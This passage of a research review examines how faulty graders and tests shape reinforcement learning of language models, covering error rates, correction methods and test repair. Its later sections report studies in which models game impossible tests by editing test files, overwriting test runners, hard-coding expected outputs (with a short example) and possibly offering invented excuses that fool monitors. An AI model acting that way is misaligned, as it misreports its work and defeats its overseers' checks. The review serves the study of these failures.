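Systematic false rejections can teach the model to avoid some correct answers, while systematic false acceptances let it earn reward without solving the problem.

When the grader accepted wrong answers close to the right one, the false acceptance rate rose to nearly 100% by about step 50. Almost every attempt then got a reward of 1, so the reward differences within each group disappeared and accuracy levelled off. The keyword "Certainly" led to a similar plateau. The models put the word at the start of their responses and mostly kept their normal working.

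When the grader rewarded the keyword "python", training collapsed. The models began to collect the reward by writing code they could not run, followed by an invented output, and they lost their ability to do the sums. The starting error rate doesn't predict such a collapse, because a rare error can become common once the model learns to trigger it. A version of Qwen already trained to follow instructions never wrote "python", and it learned normally with the same grader.

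False rejections can also make a false acceptance more harmful. Egashira and colleagues combined the rule against English with the reward for "Certainly", and rejected any answer to which both rules applied. Qwen answered in Chinese and stopped writing "Certainly", and its learning was only delayed. OLMo's performance, which had only levelled off under the "Certainly" reward alone, collapsed completely.

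In their survey, Gupta and Joshi similarly conclude that the kind of error matters more than its rate. Random errors mostly slow learning, while false acceptances that a model can learn to trigger cause plateaus or collapse. Systematic errors that the model can't turn into a reward either do bounded harm or gradually lower accuracy. Gupta and Joshi place false rejections among the milder errors because they deprive the model of something to learn from instead of rewarding wrong behaviour. They add that there is still no theory of exploitable errors comparable to the one for random errors.

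### Correcting for an estimated error rate

If a developer knows roughly how often the grader rejects correct answers, the training procedure can adjust for it. Cai and colleagues estimate the rate during training by sending a random 10% of the rejected answers to a second grader, a small language model called TinyV.

Suppose the main grader accepts 400 answers and rejects 600. TinyV checks 60 of the rejected answers and classifies 15 as correct, which suggests that about 150 of the 600 are correct. If all 400 accepted answers are also correct, the false rejection rate is 150 out of 550 correct answers, or 27%. Cai and colleagues smooth this estimate over many training steps.

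They then replace the advantage with a fixed weight. An accepted answer's weight is the false rejection rate, and a rejected answer's weight is that rate minus 1, so a rate of 25% gives +0.25 and −0.75. A correct answer passes 75% of the time, so its average weight is 0.75 × 0.25 − 0.25 × 0.75 = 0. With a false acceptance rate of 5%, a wrong answer's average weight is 0.05 × 0.25 − 0.95 × 0.75 = −0.70, or −J. On average, training therefore has no direct effect on correct answers and makes wrong ones less likely. Because the probabilities of all answers add up to 1, correct answers become more likely.

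Cai and colleagues trained four models on mathematics problems with a real rule-based grader, then tested them on six other sets, including competition problems. The table gives average accuracy at the first attempt.

| Model | Rule-based grader alone | With TinyV's reversals | With the corrected weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 31.6% | 30.1% | 33.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 50.8% | 51.2% | 53.2% |
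| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 15.9% | 14.1% | 17.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 41.1% | 39.3% | 43.1% |

The correction added between 1.4 and 2.4 points. It raised the chance of at least one success in eight attempts for two models and slightly lowered it for the other two. Simply rewarding the answers that TinyV marked correct lowered accuracy for three of the four models. This may be because TinyV accepted some wrong answers, or because it checked only a tenth of the rejections, so equally good answers got different rewards.

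The reason the correction works is less clear. The two weights are the ordinary rewards of 1 and 0 with a constant subtracted, and in the simplest form of this training, subtracting a constant does not change the expected direction of the update. Cai and colleagues acknowledge this but say that the constant matters in practice because real training uses small batches and limits the size of each update. They also have to leave out the usual comparison of rewards within a group, because it would cancel the constant.

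That omission may account for part of the gain. If the grader rejects all eight attempts, GRPO gives each an advantage of 0, while the fixed weights still penalize all of them. In a test where the grader wrongly rejected 20% of correct attempts, the results hardly changed when Cai and colleagues supplied estimates of that rate from 10% to 30%. So the exact estimate seems to matter less than the derivation suggests.

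### Errors that depend on the question

The derivation assumes that every correct answer has the same chance of being wrongly rejected. Cai and colleagues tested what happens when this is false. They set the false acceptance rate to 20%, and the false rejection rate to 5% for some answer formats and 45% for others. The same answer to the same question always got the same verdict.

Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 20.3% before training, 17.6% after training without the correction, and 31.9% after training with it. The correction therefore worked even though its assumption was violated. The uncorrected result is harder to reconcile with the theory of random errors, which predicts that the model should have improved because J was at least 0.35 for every format. The result is also much worse than the delay that Egashira and colleagues saw with their formatting rules, possibly because their grader made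 no false acceptances in those runs.

Gupta and Joshi cite experiments by Zhu and Kang on a different kind of error, in which the answer keys contained wrong answers that the model itself had produced. The correction didn't help there, even when it used the true error rates.

The rate of false rejection in code tests also tends to vary by problem. An average rate for CodeContests, for example, would hide the difference between problems whose tests reject many correct solutions and the rest. When the tests reject every attempt at a problem, all the attempts get the same weight, and changing that weight can't separate the correct ones from the incorrect ones.

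### When a delay becomes a loss

A delay does no lasting harm if training continues until the model catches up, but developers have limited time and computing power. Egashira and colleagues repeated their main experiment on a larger model, OLMo3-32B, and found the same pattern of delays, plateaus and collapse. They could run only 250 steps instead of 500, and the delayed runs finished further behind the run with a reliable grader.

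More steps may not always be enough. Many developers add a penalty that grows as the model moves away from its original behaviour. Rad and colleagues left it out of their experiments, but their theory covers it. With the penalty, training settles where the rewards and the penalty balance. A smaller J weakens the effect of the rewards, so the model settles at a lower accuracy and stays there. Gupta and Joshi use this to explain why some studies find large losses from purely random errors. El Mansouri and colleagues, for example, measured losses of 0.2 to 30.7 points with a fixed budget and this penalty.

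Faulty rewards can also lower a model's accuracy on tasks it wasn't trained on. Cai and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on mathematics with faulty rewards, then tested it on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Its accuracy fell from 73.9% to 43.9%. Accuracy stayed at 73.9% with error-free rewards and was 74.2% with the correction.

Models also differ in how much random error they tolerate. According to Gupta and Joshi, Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards on 40% of questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% without errors. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were flipped, although J is 0.4 at that rate and the theory predicts only slower learning.

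This makes it risky to generalise from one family of models. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, few used models above 32 billion parameters, and most used mathematics. Even the Python experiment flipped verdicts at random, which is not how over-specific tests fail, and the grader it treated as reliable was itself a test suite. Experiments with injected errors show clearly how a particular kind of mistake can affect learning, but they are weaker evidence about the mixture of mistakes in a real test suite. Repairing real graders and training again gives better evidence about that mixture ("Training on tests and graders that were faulty to begin with").

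## Training on tests and graders that were faulty to begin with

Some researchers have trained models on tests or graders that already had faults and compared the results with training on better ones. These experiments use faults that developers face in practice. But real test suites usually reject some correct programs and accept some wrong ones, so it is harder to tell which kind of error harmed training.

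### Problems that fail their own official solutions

*AceReason-Nemotron* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how Nvidia used GRPO to train two reasoning models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, first on mathematics and then on contest programming.

In a side experiment, they added faulty problems to the programming set. Some had tests that nobody could verify, and others had an official solution that failed at least one of the problem's own tests. The model's accuracy on the evaluation problems levelled off at a lower value. When the added problems instead had weak tests that let wrong programs pass, accuracy dropped suddenly partway through training.

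The text doesn't give the share of faulty problems, the size of the model or the final scores, so the experiment suggests that such problems do harm but doesn't show how much. It also doesn't isolate the effect of false rejection, because tests that nobody could verify may be sound, or may accept wrong programs too.

Chen and colleagues hypothesize that the plateau occurs because the model discards correct algorithms that the tests reject, and then fails other problems that need them. The models that Egashira and colleagues trained could give up a formatting mark and lose little, but a model that gives up an algorithm may have no good substitute for it.

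This explanation only works if the tests accept some attempts and reject others, because a problem with no accepted attempts doesn't change the model. A test that accepts only one of many valid outputs therefore fits the explanation better than a wrong answer key does.

Chen and colleagues report that learning stopped, and a shortage of usable problems probably doesn't explain this. Each training step used 128 problems. If a quarter of them could never yield a reward, the model would learn from at most 96, which should mostly slow learning rather than stop it.

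One could test these explanations by replacing the faulty problems with sound ones that are far too hard for the model. These would waste the same effort without penalising any correct algorithm. If accuracy still levelled off at the same point, wasted effort would be enough to explain it, without supposing that the model had discarded correct algorithms.

One could also check which algorithms a model uses less often after training on faulty tests. If the tests reject a correct graph search, the model should use that search less and lose accuracy mainly on graph problems. Chen and colleagues already sort their evaluation problems by topic, such as graphs or strings, so accuracy could be compared across topics. They use a language model to assign topics where the contest site supplies no tags.

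### The old and new CodeContests tests

Wang and colleagues compared training on the original CodeContests tests with training on their own tests, CodeContests+. They first fine-tuned the language model Qwen2.5-32B on examples of reasoning. From CodeContests+, they used only problems whose tests had true positive and true negative rates of at least 90%. They measured accuracy on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of recent contest problems, averaging over 15 answers to each problem.

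| Difficulty | Old tests | New tests | Gain in points | Reduction in failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 95.8% | 96.5% | 0.7 | 17% |
| Medium | 78.6% | 81.2% | 2.6 | 12% |
| Hard | 32.9% | 34.0% | 1.1 | 2% |

The new tests gave better results at every level, but the gains are small and the paper gives no margins of error.

The experiment can't show how much of the gain came from fewer false rejections. The filter set a minimum for both rates, so it removed suites that accepted many wrong programs as well as suites that rejected many correct ones. The two runs may also have used different problems. The paper says in one place that they used the same ones, but in another that it compared the filtered subset with the original CodeContests. If the problems differed, that difference could explain part of the gain.

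The old tests rejected nearly every correct submission on more than 4,000 problems, yet the difference was smaller than that might suggest. The training method, DAPO, probably limited the damage because it replaces problems that have no accepted attempt with others, so these test suites mainly wasted computing time.

A cleaner experiment would test the two kinds of repair separately. Removing invalid inputs and adding checkers would mostly reduce false rejection, while adding harder inputs would mostly reduce false acceptance. Training one model with each kind of repair, one with both and one with neither would show what each contributes.

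Zhang (2026) ran a comparison of this kind for false acceptance in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*. Each pair of runs trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model on the same 250 MBPP problems, with the same random seeds and number of steps but different tests. One run used MBPP's original tests, about three per problem, and the other used the extra tests from MBPP+, about a hundred per problem. Over five pairs, the stricter tests improved performance on new problems by an average of just 0.20 points, with a 95% upper bound of 0.75.

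Even this design mixed false acceptance with false rejection. Zhang audited 2,821 programs that had passed the original tests but failed the extra ones, and verified only about half as wrong. Many of the rest were probably correct, so the stricter tests seem to have replaced some false acceptances with false rejections. A matching experiment on false rejection would need two test suites that accept the same wrong programs and differ only in how many correct ones they reject.

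### Rejected answers in mathematics

The closest thing to a clean comparison comes from mathematics. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) kept the questions, model and training method the same and changed only the grader. Their work began with the audit of 226,000 rejected answers that Gupta and Joshi cite.

For the audit, a 7-billion-parameter model answered each of more than 250,000 problems four times. Xu and colleagues collected the answers that Prime Verifier, a widely used rule-based grader, had rejected even though they were in the required format. They counted an answer as correct only if two language models both judged it correct. Of the collected answers, 87,000 (38.5%) met this standard. A manual check of 200 of those found only one that was wrong.

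The false rejection rate, meaning the share of correct answers that were rejected, is much lower than 38.5%, which is the share of the 226,000 audited rejections that were correct. There were a million answers in total, four for each of 250,000 problems. If Prime Verifier accepted all the other answers, and all of those were correct, it rejected about 10% of correct answers. The rate would be higher if the audit left out many answers for lacking the required format.

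Many of the rejections resemble those caused by faulty code tests. Some rejected answers give the right pairs of numbers in a different order, just as the test that expects `[2, 7]` rejects `[7, 2]`. Others have "1 and 3" instead of "1,3", or leave out a degree sign.

Xu and colleagues also measured how such mistakes affect training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 5,000 difficult questions, with eight attempts at each, and had the two judges recheck Prime Verifier's verdicts. Prime Verifier wrongly rejected about 20% of all attempts. Early in training, it accepted no attempts on 50% of the questions, while the judges accepted none on 35%. So on 15% of the questions, every attempt got a reward of 0 even though at least one was correct. The gap narrowed later in training.

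The paper also offers a proof that false rejections slow learning. One part of the proof holds only if the gap between the model's success rates with and without false rejections stays the same from one training step to the next. But then both rates would rise by the same amount per training step, which would mean that false rejections don't slow learning. The experiment is therefore much better evidence than the proof.

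### Adding a second grader

TinyV, the second grader in Cai and colleagues' experiments, is a 1.5-billion-parameter model that Xu and colleagues fine-tuned on 159,000 answers, half of them correct. During training, it checks only the answers that Prime Verifier rejects, so it can reverse a false rejection but not a false acceptance. It adds about 6% to the training cost.

To test it, Xu and colleagues trained both Qwen models on 5,000 questions where the audit had found false rejections. The table shows accuracy after training. (MATH, AMC and Olympiad are sets of competition-style questions.)

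| Test set | Qwen2.5-7B, rules only | Qwen2.5-7B, with TinyV | Math-7B, rules only | Math-7B, with TinyV |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HardVerify-Math | 58.64% | 68.68% | 62.65% | 69.08% |
| MATH | 72.40% | 73.40% | 79.80% | 80.80% |
| AMC | 44.58% | 43.37% | 48.19% | 53.01% |
| Olympiad | 31.65% | 32.40% | 38.04% | 37.00% |
| Average | 51.82% | 54.46% | 57.17% | 59.97% |

The models trained with TinyV learned faster and finished with higher average scores. But nearly all of Qwen2.5-7B's gain came from HardVerify-Math, a set of 250 questions that Xu and colleagues chose because their answers are hard to check. On the other three sets, the average gain was 0.2 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 1.6 for the mathematics model. The AMC scores are consistent with a set of 83 questions, so the mathematics model's 4.8-point gain there would be four more correct answers.

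The choice of grader also affects these scores. Xu and colleagues graded HardVerify-Math with language models but used Prime Verifier for the other three sets. Training on Prime Verifier's verdicts favors answers in the formats it accepts, while training with TinyV favors them less. The three older sets may therefore understate the benefit of TinyV.

The benefit would probably be smaller on an ordinary training set, because false rejections would be less common. TinyV must also accept some wrong answers, and Gupta and Joshi note that its false acceptance rate has not been reported. In Cai and colleagues' experiments, TinyV checked only a tenth of the rejections, and reversing them mostly lowered accuracy.

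Other attempts to improve on rule-based graders have had mixed results. According to Gupta and Joshi, a grader that consults a language model after a rule-based check added 2.3 points but increased training time by 25.7%. Another grader, xVerify, was far more accurate than the rule-based grader it replaced but improved the trained model by only 0.8 points.

Using an additional grader is harder in programming, where it must judge a whole program instead of comparing two short answers. Gupta and Joshi cite experiments by Plesner and colleagues in which the best reward was 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter grader and 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter one.

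### Cleaning a set of programming problems

Builders of code-training sets mostly try to remove faulty tests before training starts. The basic check is to run known correct solutions through the tests. Chen and colleagues took problems from contest sites with public tests, such as AtCoder and LeetCode, and dropped any with incorrect tests or no official solution. They also dropped problems that need a special judge, depend on images or have weak tests. After these and other filters, 8,520 problems remained, though they don't report how many they started with. The programming stage of training, which used this small set, still raised the 7-billion-parameter model's LiveCodeBench score from 44.4% to 51.8%.

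Repairing faulty problems preserves more of them than discarding them. Wang and colleagues dropped only about 1,900 of the 13,610 CodeContests problems, such as those without a statement or any correct submission, and repaired the rest. After the repairs, almost twice as many problems met the 90% standard for both rates as with the original tests. Even the smallest version, with about 25 tests per problem instead of 101, had over 80% more usable problems than the original.

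Another repair is to delete individual tests. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) describes a procedure that removes the worst generated tests first, up to a limit, so as not to lose the whole problem over one invalid or oversized input. If the remaining tests still fail too many correct solutions, the procedure rejects those tests. In one such case, a new test caught a wrong program but used inputs so large that most correct solutions ran out of time.

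It isn't always obvious whether a rejection is false. On one problem, the added tests cut the false acceptance rate from 20.28% to 3.00%, but they also cut the pass rate of solutions labeled correct from 100% to 80.52%. The researchers kept the tests because manual inspection suggested that the problem was hard and the original tests had missed many of its subtleties. On another problem, inspection confirmed that a valid new test had exposed real bugs in solutions labeled correct. A rule that every such solution must pass would have excluded that test.

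Repository tasks have fewer known solutions, and the reference solution passes even an over-specific test. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* therefore requires the audit to confirm each part of a test it flags as over-specific by producing another reasonable patch, running it and showing that the test rejects it.

Detecting flaky tests takes repeated runs of a known solution, which builders can do once, before training. If a suite rejects a correct program 22% of the time, as in the earlier example with 50 tests, a single run will usually miss the fault, but ten independent runs will reveal it 92% of the time.

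Repeating every test during training would be slow. With 64 parallel workers, Chen and colleagues needed about 552 seconds to test 1,024 programs, compared with 3.9 seconds to check 1,024 mathematics answers. A training step with 128 problems and eight attempts at each produces 1,024 programs, so running all the tests three times instead of once would add about 18 minutes per step on the same machine. Wang and colleagues use a faster method to prevent some unstable verdicts, giving each program two processor cores to itself so that other jobs don't slow it down.

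### Hard problems that disappear with the faulty ones

Builders also use a model's own attempts to filter problems. Chen and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, try each programming problem eight times, and they dropped every problem it never solved. They had found that mathematics questions R1 never solved were often ambiguous or garbled by text recognition. The rule probably removes many faulty tests, but it removes hard problems too:

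| R1's chance of solving a sound problem | Chance that the filter drops it |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.4% |
| 20% | 17% |
| 10% | 43% |
| 5% | 66% |

The filter also misses some faulty tests. Suppose R1 solves an easy problem 95% of the time, but the tests reject 90% of correct programs at random. Each attempt then has a 9.5% chance of passing, so there is a 55% chance that at least one of the eight attempts passes. If one does, the problem stays in the training set, labeled as difficult.

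Removing the hardest problems from the training data may do little harm to a small model, since it would rarely solve a problem that R1 failed eight times, but a model stronger than R1 could learn from them. Hard problems were also the most useful in the mathematics stage of AceReason-Nemotron. At one point in that stage, training on all 49,000 questions raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score on a 2024 competition from 62.2% to 63.3%, while training on only the 2,200 hardest raised it to 65.9%.

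Removing easy problems from a training set can raise the share of problems with faulty tests. Chen and colleagues filter out programming problems that have become relatively easy for the model as training goes on. A problem whose tests reject most correct programs never looks easy, so it stays. If 50 of 1,000 problems have such tests and filtering removes 800 of the others, the faulty share rises from 5% to 25%.

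Keeping only problems that are easy to grade can also lower scores. Xu and colleagues also trained both Qwen models on 5,000 questions with simple answers, using Prime Verifier alone. The models averaged 49.18% and 56.64%, compared with 51.82% and 57.17% after training on questions where Prime Verifier had made false rejections. The two sets came from different sources, so ease of grading may not be the only cause. Most of the difference was on HardVerify-Math, and the mathematics model did better on AMC after training on the simple-answer questions.

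Builders who have several independent correct solutions can avoid part of this loss. If those solutions pass the tests and the model never does, the problem is probably hard and worth keeping. If the solutions also fail, the tests need repair. When a new problem has no known solutions, builders can't tell from eight failed attempts whether the problem is hard or the tests are faulty, so someone has to examine it.

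## Tests that no correct solution can pass

If nobody examines a problem whose tests reject every correct program, it may stay in the training set. Honest attempts at it never earn a reward, so training reinforces only attempts that match the test instead of the task. This links false rejection to cheating, but only when the tests reject every correct program. When a grader rejects only some correct answers, a model can still earn its reward honestly by switching to the accepted kind, as Qwen did when it avoided English.

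### From one rewarded cheat to a habit

The wrong answer key for the pair problem, which expects `find_pair([1, 4, 6, 9], 10)` to return 1 and 8, is a test of this kind. Eight honest attempts would all fail and leave the model unchanged. If one of the eight instead contains a line that returns 1 and 8 for that exact list, training reinforces that attempt and makes the seven honest ones less likely. (The update makes the whole attempt more likely, including any sound code around the extra line, so it reinforces some honest programming too.)

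Youden's index, J, leads to the same conclusion. When no correct solution can pass a problem's tests, the false rejection rate is 1, so J = 1 − *f* − 1 = −*f*, where *f* is the false acceptance rate. J is zero while every attempt fails and becomes negative once a cheat passes. However, the theory behind J assumes that errors are random, and a cheat exploits a systematic error.

A test that no correct solution can pass can reinforce cheating only if the model sometimes tries to cheat and succeeds. If one attempt in 1,000 is a successful cheat, a group of eight attempts contains at least one about 0.8% of the time, so 1,000 groups would produce about eight rewarded cheats. Cheating is much easier if the model can see the test. Otherwise it has to guess the expected result or recall it, as GPT-5.2 may have done on its near-impossible SWE-bench tasks.

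Some models learn to cheat much more readily than others. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments by Khalifa and colleagues in which models could overwrite the software that tested them. Only two of eight models learned to do this through reinforcement learning alone. Six models were first trained on worked examples, 1.2% of which contained cheating. Two of these began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and the other four cheated little or not at all.

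The habit must also carry over to other problems. On a solvable problem, an honest solution gets the same reward as one that special-cases the tests, so training favours cheating there only if cheating succeeds more often.

People who build problem sets often drop problems that a model never solves, as Chen and colleagues did with DeepSeek-R1. This could make matters worse, because it removes the impossible problems that the model fails honestly and keeps the ones it passes by cheating.

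### Contradictory tests on purpose

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures how often models pass tests that contradict the task. It uses 103 hard contest problems from LiveCodeBench and the tasks from SWE-bench Verified, whose tests Claude Sonnet 4 altered in two ways. A one-off change replaces a single expected value, so a test that required `f(2)` to equal 4 now requires 5. A conflicting change keeps the original test and adds the altered one, so `f(2)` has to equal both 4 and 5.

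For the SWE-bench tasks, Zhong and colleagues ran the original fix and an empty patch against the altered tests and removed any test change that either one passed. This removed 8.8% of the one-off changes and 3.4% of the conflicting ones. They also dropped tasks whose original fix failed in their own environment, which left 349 tasks. They skipped the check for the contest problems because they had no standard solutions for them.

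Agents could read and edit the tests, and they could submit repeatedly and see which tests had failed. The instructions told them not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if a test contradicted the specification. Zhong and colleagues counted every pass as cheating. GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks but only 2.9% of the one-off contest problems. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, they also tried giving agents a way to end the attempt by asking for human help:

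| Model | Passed, usual setting | Passed, with the option to ask for help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 50% | A much smaller fall than for the other two |
| o3 | 49% | 12% |

Some agents edited the tests, which was the Claude models' main method. Others instead wrote code that behaved differently when the tests ran it.

The prompt's wording made a large difference on the contest problems. GPT-5 passed 92% of the conflicting versions with a looser prompt, but only 1% when the prompt told it to stop at a flawed test and not to fit the code to that test. The same change lowered o3's rate from above 85% to 33%. Stricter wording helped less on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, where GPT-5's rate fell from 66% to 54% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%.

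Hiding the tests reduced passes on the impossible tasks to nearly zero, which supports the point that a model usually needs to see a test to cheat on it. But it also lowered scores on the original tasks, since agents use tests to find their own mistakes. Making the tests read-only restored those scores and stopped agents from editing the tests, but it didn't stop the other ways of cheating.

Models cheated more on impossible versions of easy tasks than on impossible versions of hard ones, which fits the argument less well. Zhong and colleagues suggest that even a shortcut may require understanding the codebase, so a problem can be too hard both to solve and to cheat on.

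### Models from 2026

Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, ran a similar experiment on newer models. They wrote 20 small Python tasks, each with five tests, one of which contradicted the task's description. Each model made 120 attempts. An attempt counted as cheating if the agent edited the test file or if its program passed the contradictory test.

| Model | Cheated | Clearly explained the conflict, among attempts that cheated |
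| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65% | 29% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 69% | 36% |
| Kimi K3 | 69% | 84% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86% | 18% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100% | 0% |

(Claude helped the researchers write the data collection code. They published the code and transcripts so that others can check the results.)

The instructions partly explain the high rates. The agent was told to follow the specification and that the task would be accepted when all tests passed, but not which took priority. When Ozer and Nti added a sentence giving the specification priority and telling the agent to leave a contradictory test failing and report it, none of the seven models cheated in 280 further attempts. So the table mostly shows how each model resolves conflicting instructions, and its rates aren't comparable with those from ImpossibleBench.

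Repeated failure seems to encourage cheating within a task. When the prompt mentioned earlier failures and criticism, the combined cheating rate for GPT-5.6 Sol, Qwen and DeepSeek rose from 68% to 86%, although Ozer and Nti had not planned this comparison. In ImpossibleBench, allowing several submissions instead of one raised the average cheating rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks from 33% to 38%.

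Developers also measure this behaviour and report it in system cards, the documents they publish with new models. Anthropic's (2025) card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 includes tests for reward hacking, which means earning a reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. Taucher (2025), in a post on a forum for users of the Lean proof language, quotes the card's two examples: hard-coding, where a program directly outputs the expected values, and special-casing, where a solution is not general enough. According to the card, the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7 tended to do this. Anthropic later corrected the card's figures for a set of impossible tasks.

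*Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's findings, reports a hacking rate of 37.5% on impossible coding problems for Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model. With a prompt against hacking, the rate was 20.0%. Both were lower than the rates for all of Anthropic's previous models.

All these results come from evaluating finished models. They show that many models will fit code to a bad test, but not that bad tests in training taught them to. A model may do the same with good tests. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked two agents to rebuild a data table as a reusable library, with 222 tests that a correct library could pass. In eleven runs, the agent used the tests during development, and every one of these runs scored 221 or 222. In seven of them, the agent put some of the tested behaviour directly into a demonstration page and left that part of the library unused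 or missing.

### Scarce rewards during training

Gupta and Joshi write in their survey that hacking returns most readily when legitimate reward is scarce. The evidence comes from *From Rebound to Remedy*, in which Wu and Tang (2026) trained two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, with GRPO on medium and hard programming problems. A program earned 0.5 for compiling and another 3 for passing every test. Wu and Tang deliberately let the models overwrite the function that ran the tests, but never prompted them to do so.

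For about the first ten training steps, the models replaced the tests in many attempts, but their own programs usually failed the new tests. They then mostly tried to solve the problems, with little success. After about step 25, they went back to replacing the tests, this time with ones that any program would pass. By the end, Phi cheated on 99.9% of new problems and Llama on 78.9%. Without access to the tests, Phi solved 1.2% of the problems, while a copy trained without that access solved 15.2%.

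Wu and Tang tested whether scarce rewards caused the return to cheating by making honest success easier and then harder. Given easy and medium problems, Phi kept solving them and never went back to cheating, while Llama solved fewer and did go back. They then limited how many correct programs could influence each training step, with limits from 50 down to 10 out of 256 attempts. The lower the limit, the sooner both models returned to cheating.

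This limit resembles false rejection, since correct programs go unrewarded. It's milder in one respect, because a false rejection would also push the model away from those programs. But the tests in this experiment were sound, and one cheat worked on every problem. In a real training set with a few impossible problems, honest work would still earn rewards on the others. The result therefore supports the claim that scarcity makes cheating more attractive, but gives little indication of how many faulty problems would be needed for that to happen.

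In another training experiment, rewarded cheating spread to new coding tasks, but unevenly. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained the open model gpt-oss-20b in coding environments that agents could game. Its cheating rate rose from 3% to 38% on the contest problems from ImpossibleBench, which it had not trained on, but only slightly on the SWE-bench tasks. Some versions of the model had first learned a set of written rules, including one against gaming evaluations, but still learned to cheat on ImpossibleBench.

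Khursheed and colleagues chose environments that could be gamed, but honest solutions may still have passed in them. Neither they nor Wu and Tang varied the number of impossible problems. A direct experiment would train the same model with and without a small share of impossible problems, keep the tests visible, and then compare cheating on new tasks.

Gupta and Joshi report that, in experiments by Khalifa and colleagues, removing the examples that had earned their reward by cheating eliminated the cheating that models had learned from them. This is some evidence for removing bad examples, but the experiments didn't measure the benefit of removing impossible tests.

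### An odd test and two ways to pass it

Training against special-casing requires someone to recognise it, which can be hard. Suppose a task says "return a person's initials in capitals", and one visible test expects "LB" for "ludwig van beethoven". Here is one program that passes:

```python
def initials(name):
    words = [w for w in name.split() if w not in {"van", "von", "de"}]
    return "".join(w[0].upper() for w in words)
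```

Here is another:

```python
def initials(name):
    if name == "ludwig van beethoven":
        return "LB"
    return "".join(w[0].upper() for w in name.split())
```

New inputs are the easiest way to tell the two programs apart. For "vincent van gogh", the program with the word list returns "VG", so it applies a rule that accounts for the test's expected answer. The program with the stored name returns "VVG", so it only hard-codes one answer. But a more general program isn't necessarily correct. For "van morrison", the program with the word list returns "M", while the one with the stored name returns the correct "VM".

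How both programs should be judged depends on the specification. As written, it leaves open whether "van" counts, so skipping it is a reasonable reading. If it said "the first letter of every word", the test would contradict it and both programs would be wrong. The program with the word list would be wrong for every name that contains "van", and the program with the stored name would be wrong for only one person's name. Ozer and Nti count both approaches as cheating. In one of their tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol dropped a rule that the specification required, and in another, Gemini returned the expected value for the exact input in the test.

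Whether the model could see the test also matters. A programmer who sees it may reasonably treat it as part of the requirements, especially if told to make all tests pass. If the test was hidden, the model could still have written the word list from ordinary knowledge of names, but a stored answer for Beethoven would suggest that it had seen the test before, perhaps in its training data.

The same ambiguity affects ImpossibleBench, where any solution that passes is supposed to have cheated. In one published example, the task is to change an error message so that it names a missing attribute instead of the property that tried to use it. The altered tests check for both names. A message such as "no attribute random_attr, needed by prop" would contain both and arguably do what the user asked. Similarly, a one-off change to wording that the description never specified would be arbitrary but wouldn't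 contradict anything.

In another example, Django was supposed to prefer a new option name, `database`, over the old `db`, but the altered test required it to prefer the old one. Claude Opus 4.1 followed the test and cited backward compatibility. A second model, used as a monitor, accepted the explanation, and Zhong and colleagues couldn't tell whether Opus had invented an excuse or misunderstood the task. Their monitors caught 86% to 89% of the passes on contest problems but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench tasks.

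A stricter rule would catch more cheating but also reject more legitimate code. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) lists principles for models that include never special-casing the inputs used for evaluation, reporting conflicts between the tests and the specification, and assuming gaming when uncertain. A grader that applied the last principle to the initials task might reject the program with the word list, which would be a false rejection if the specification allows that reading.
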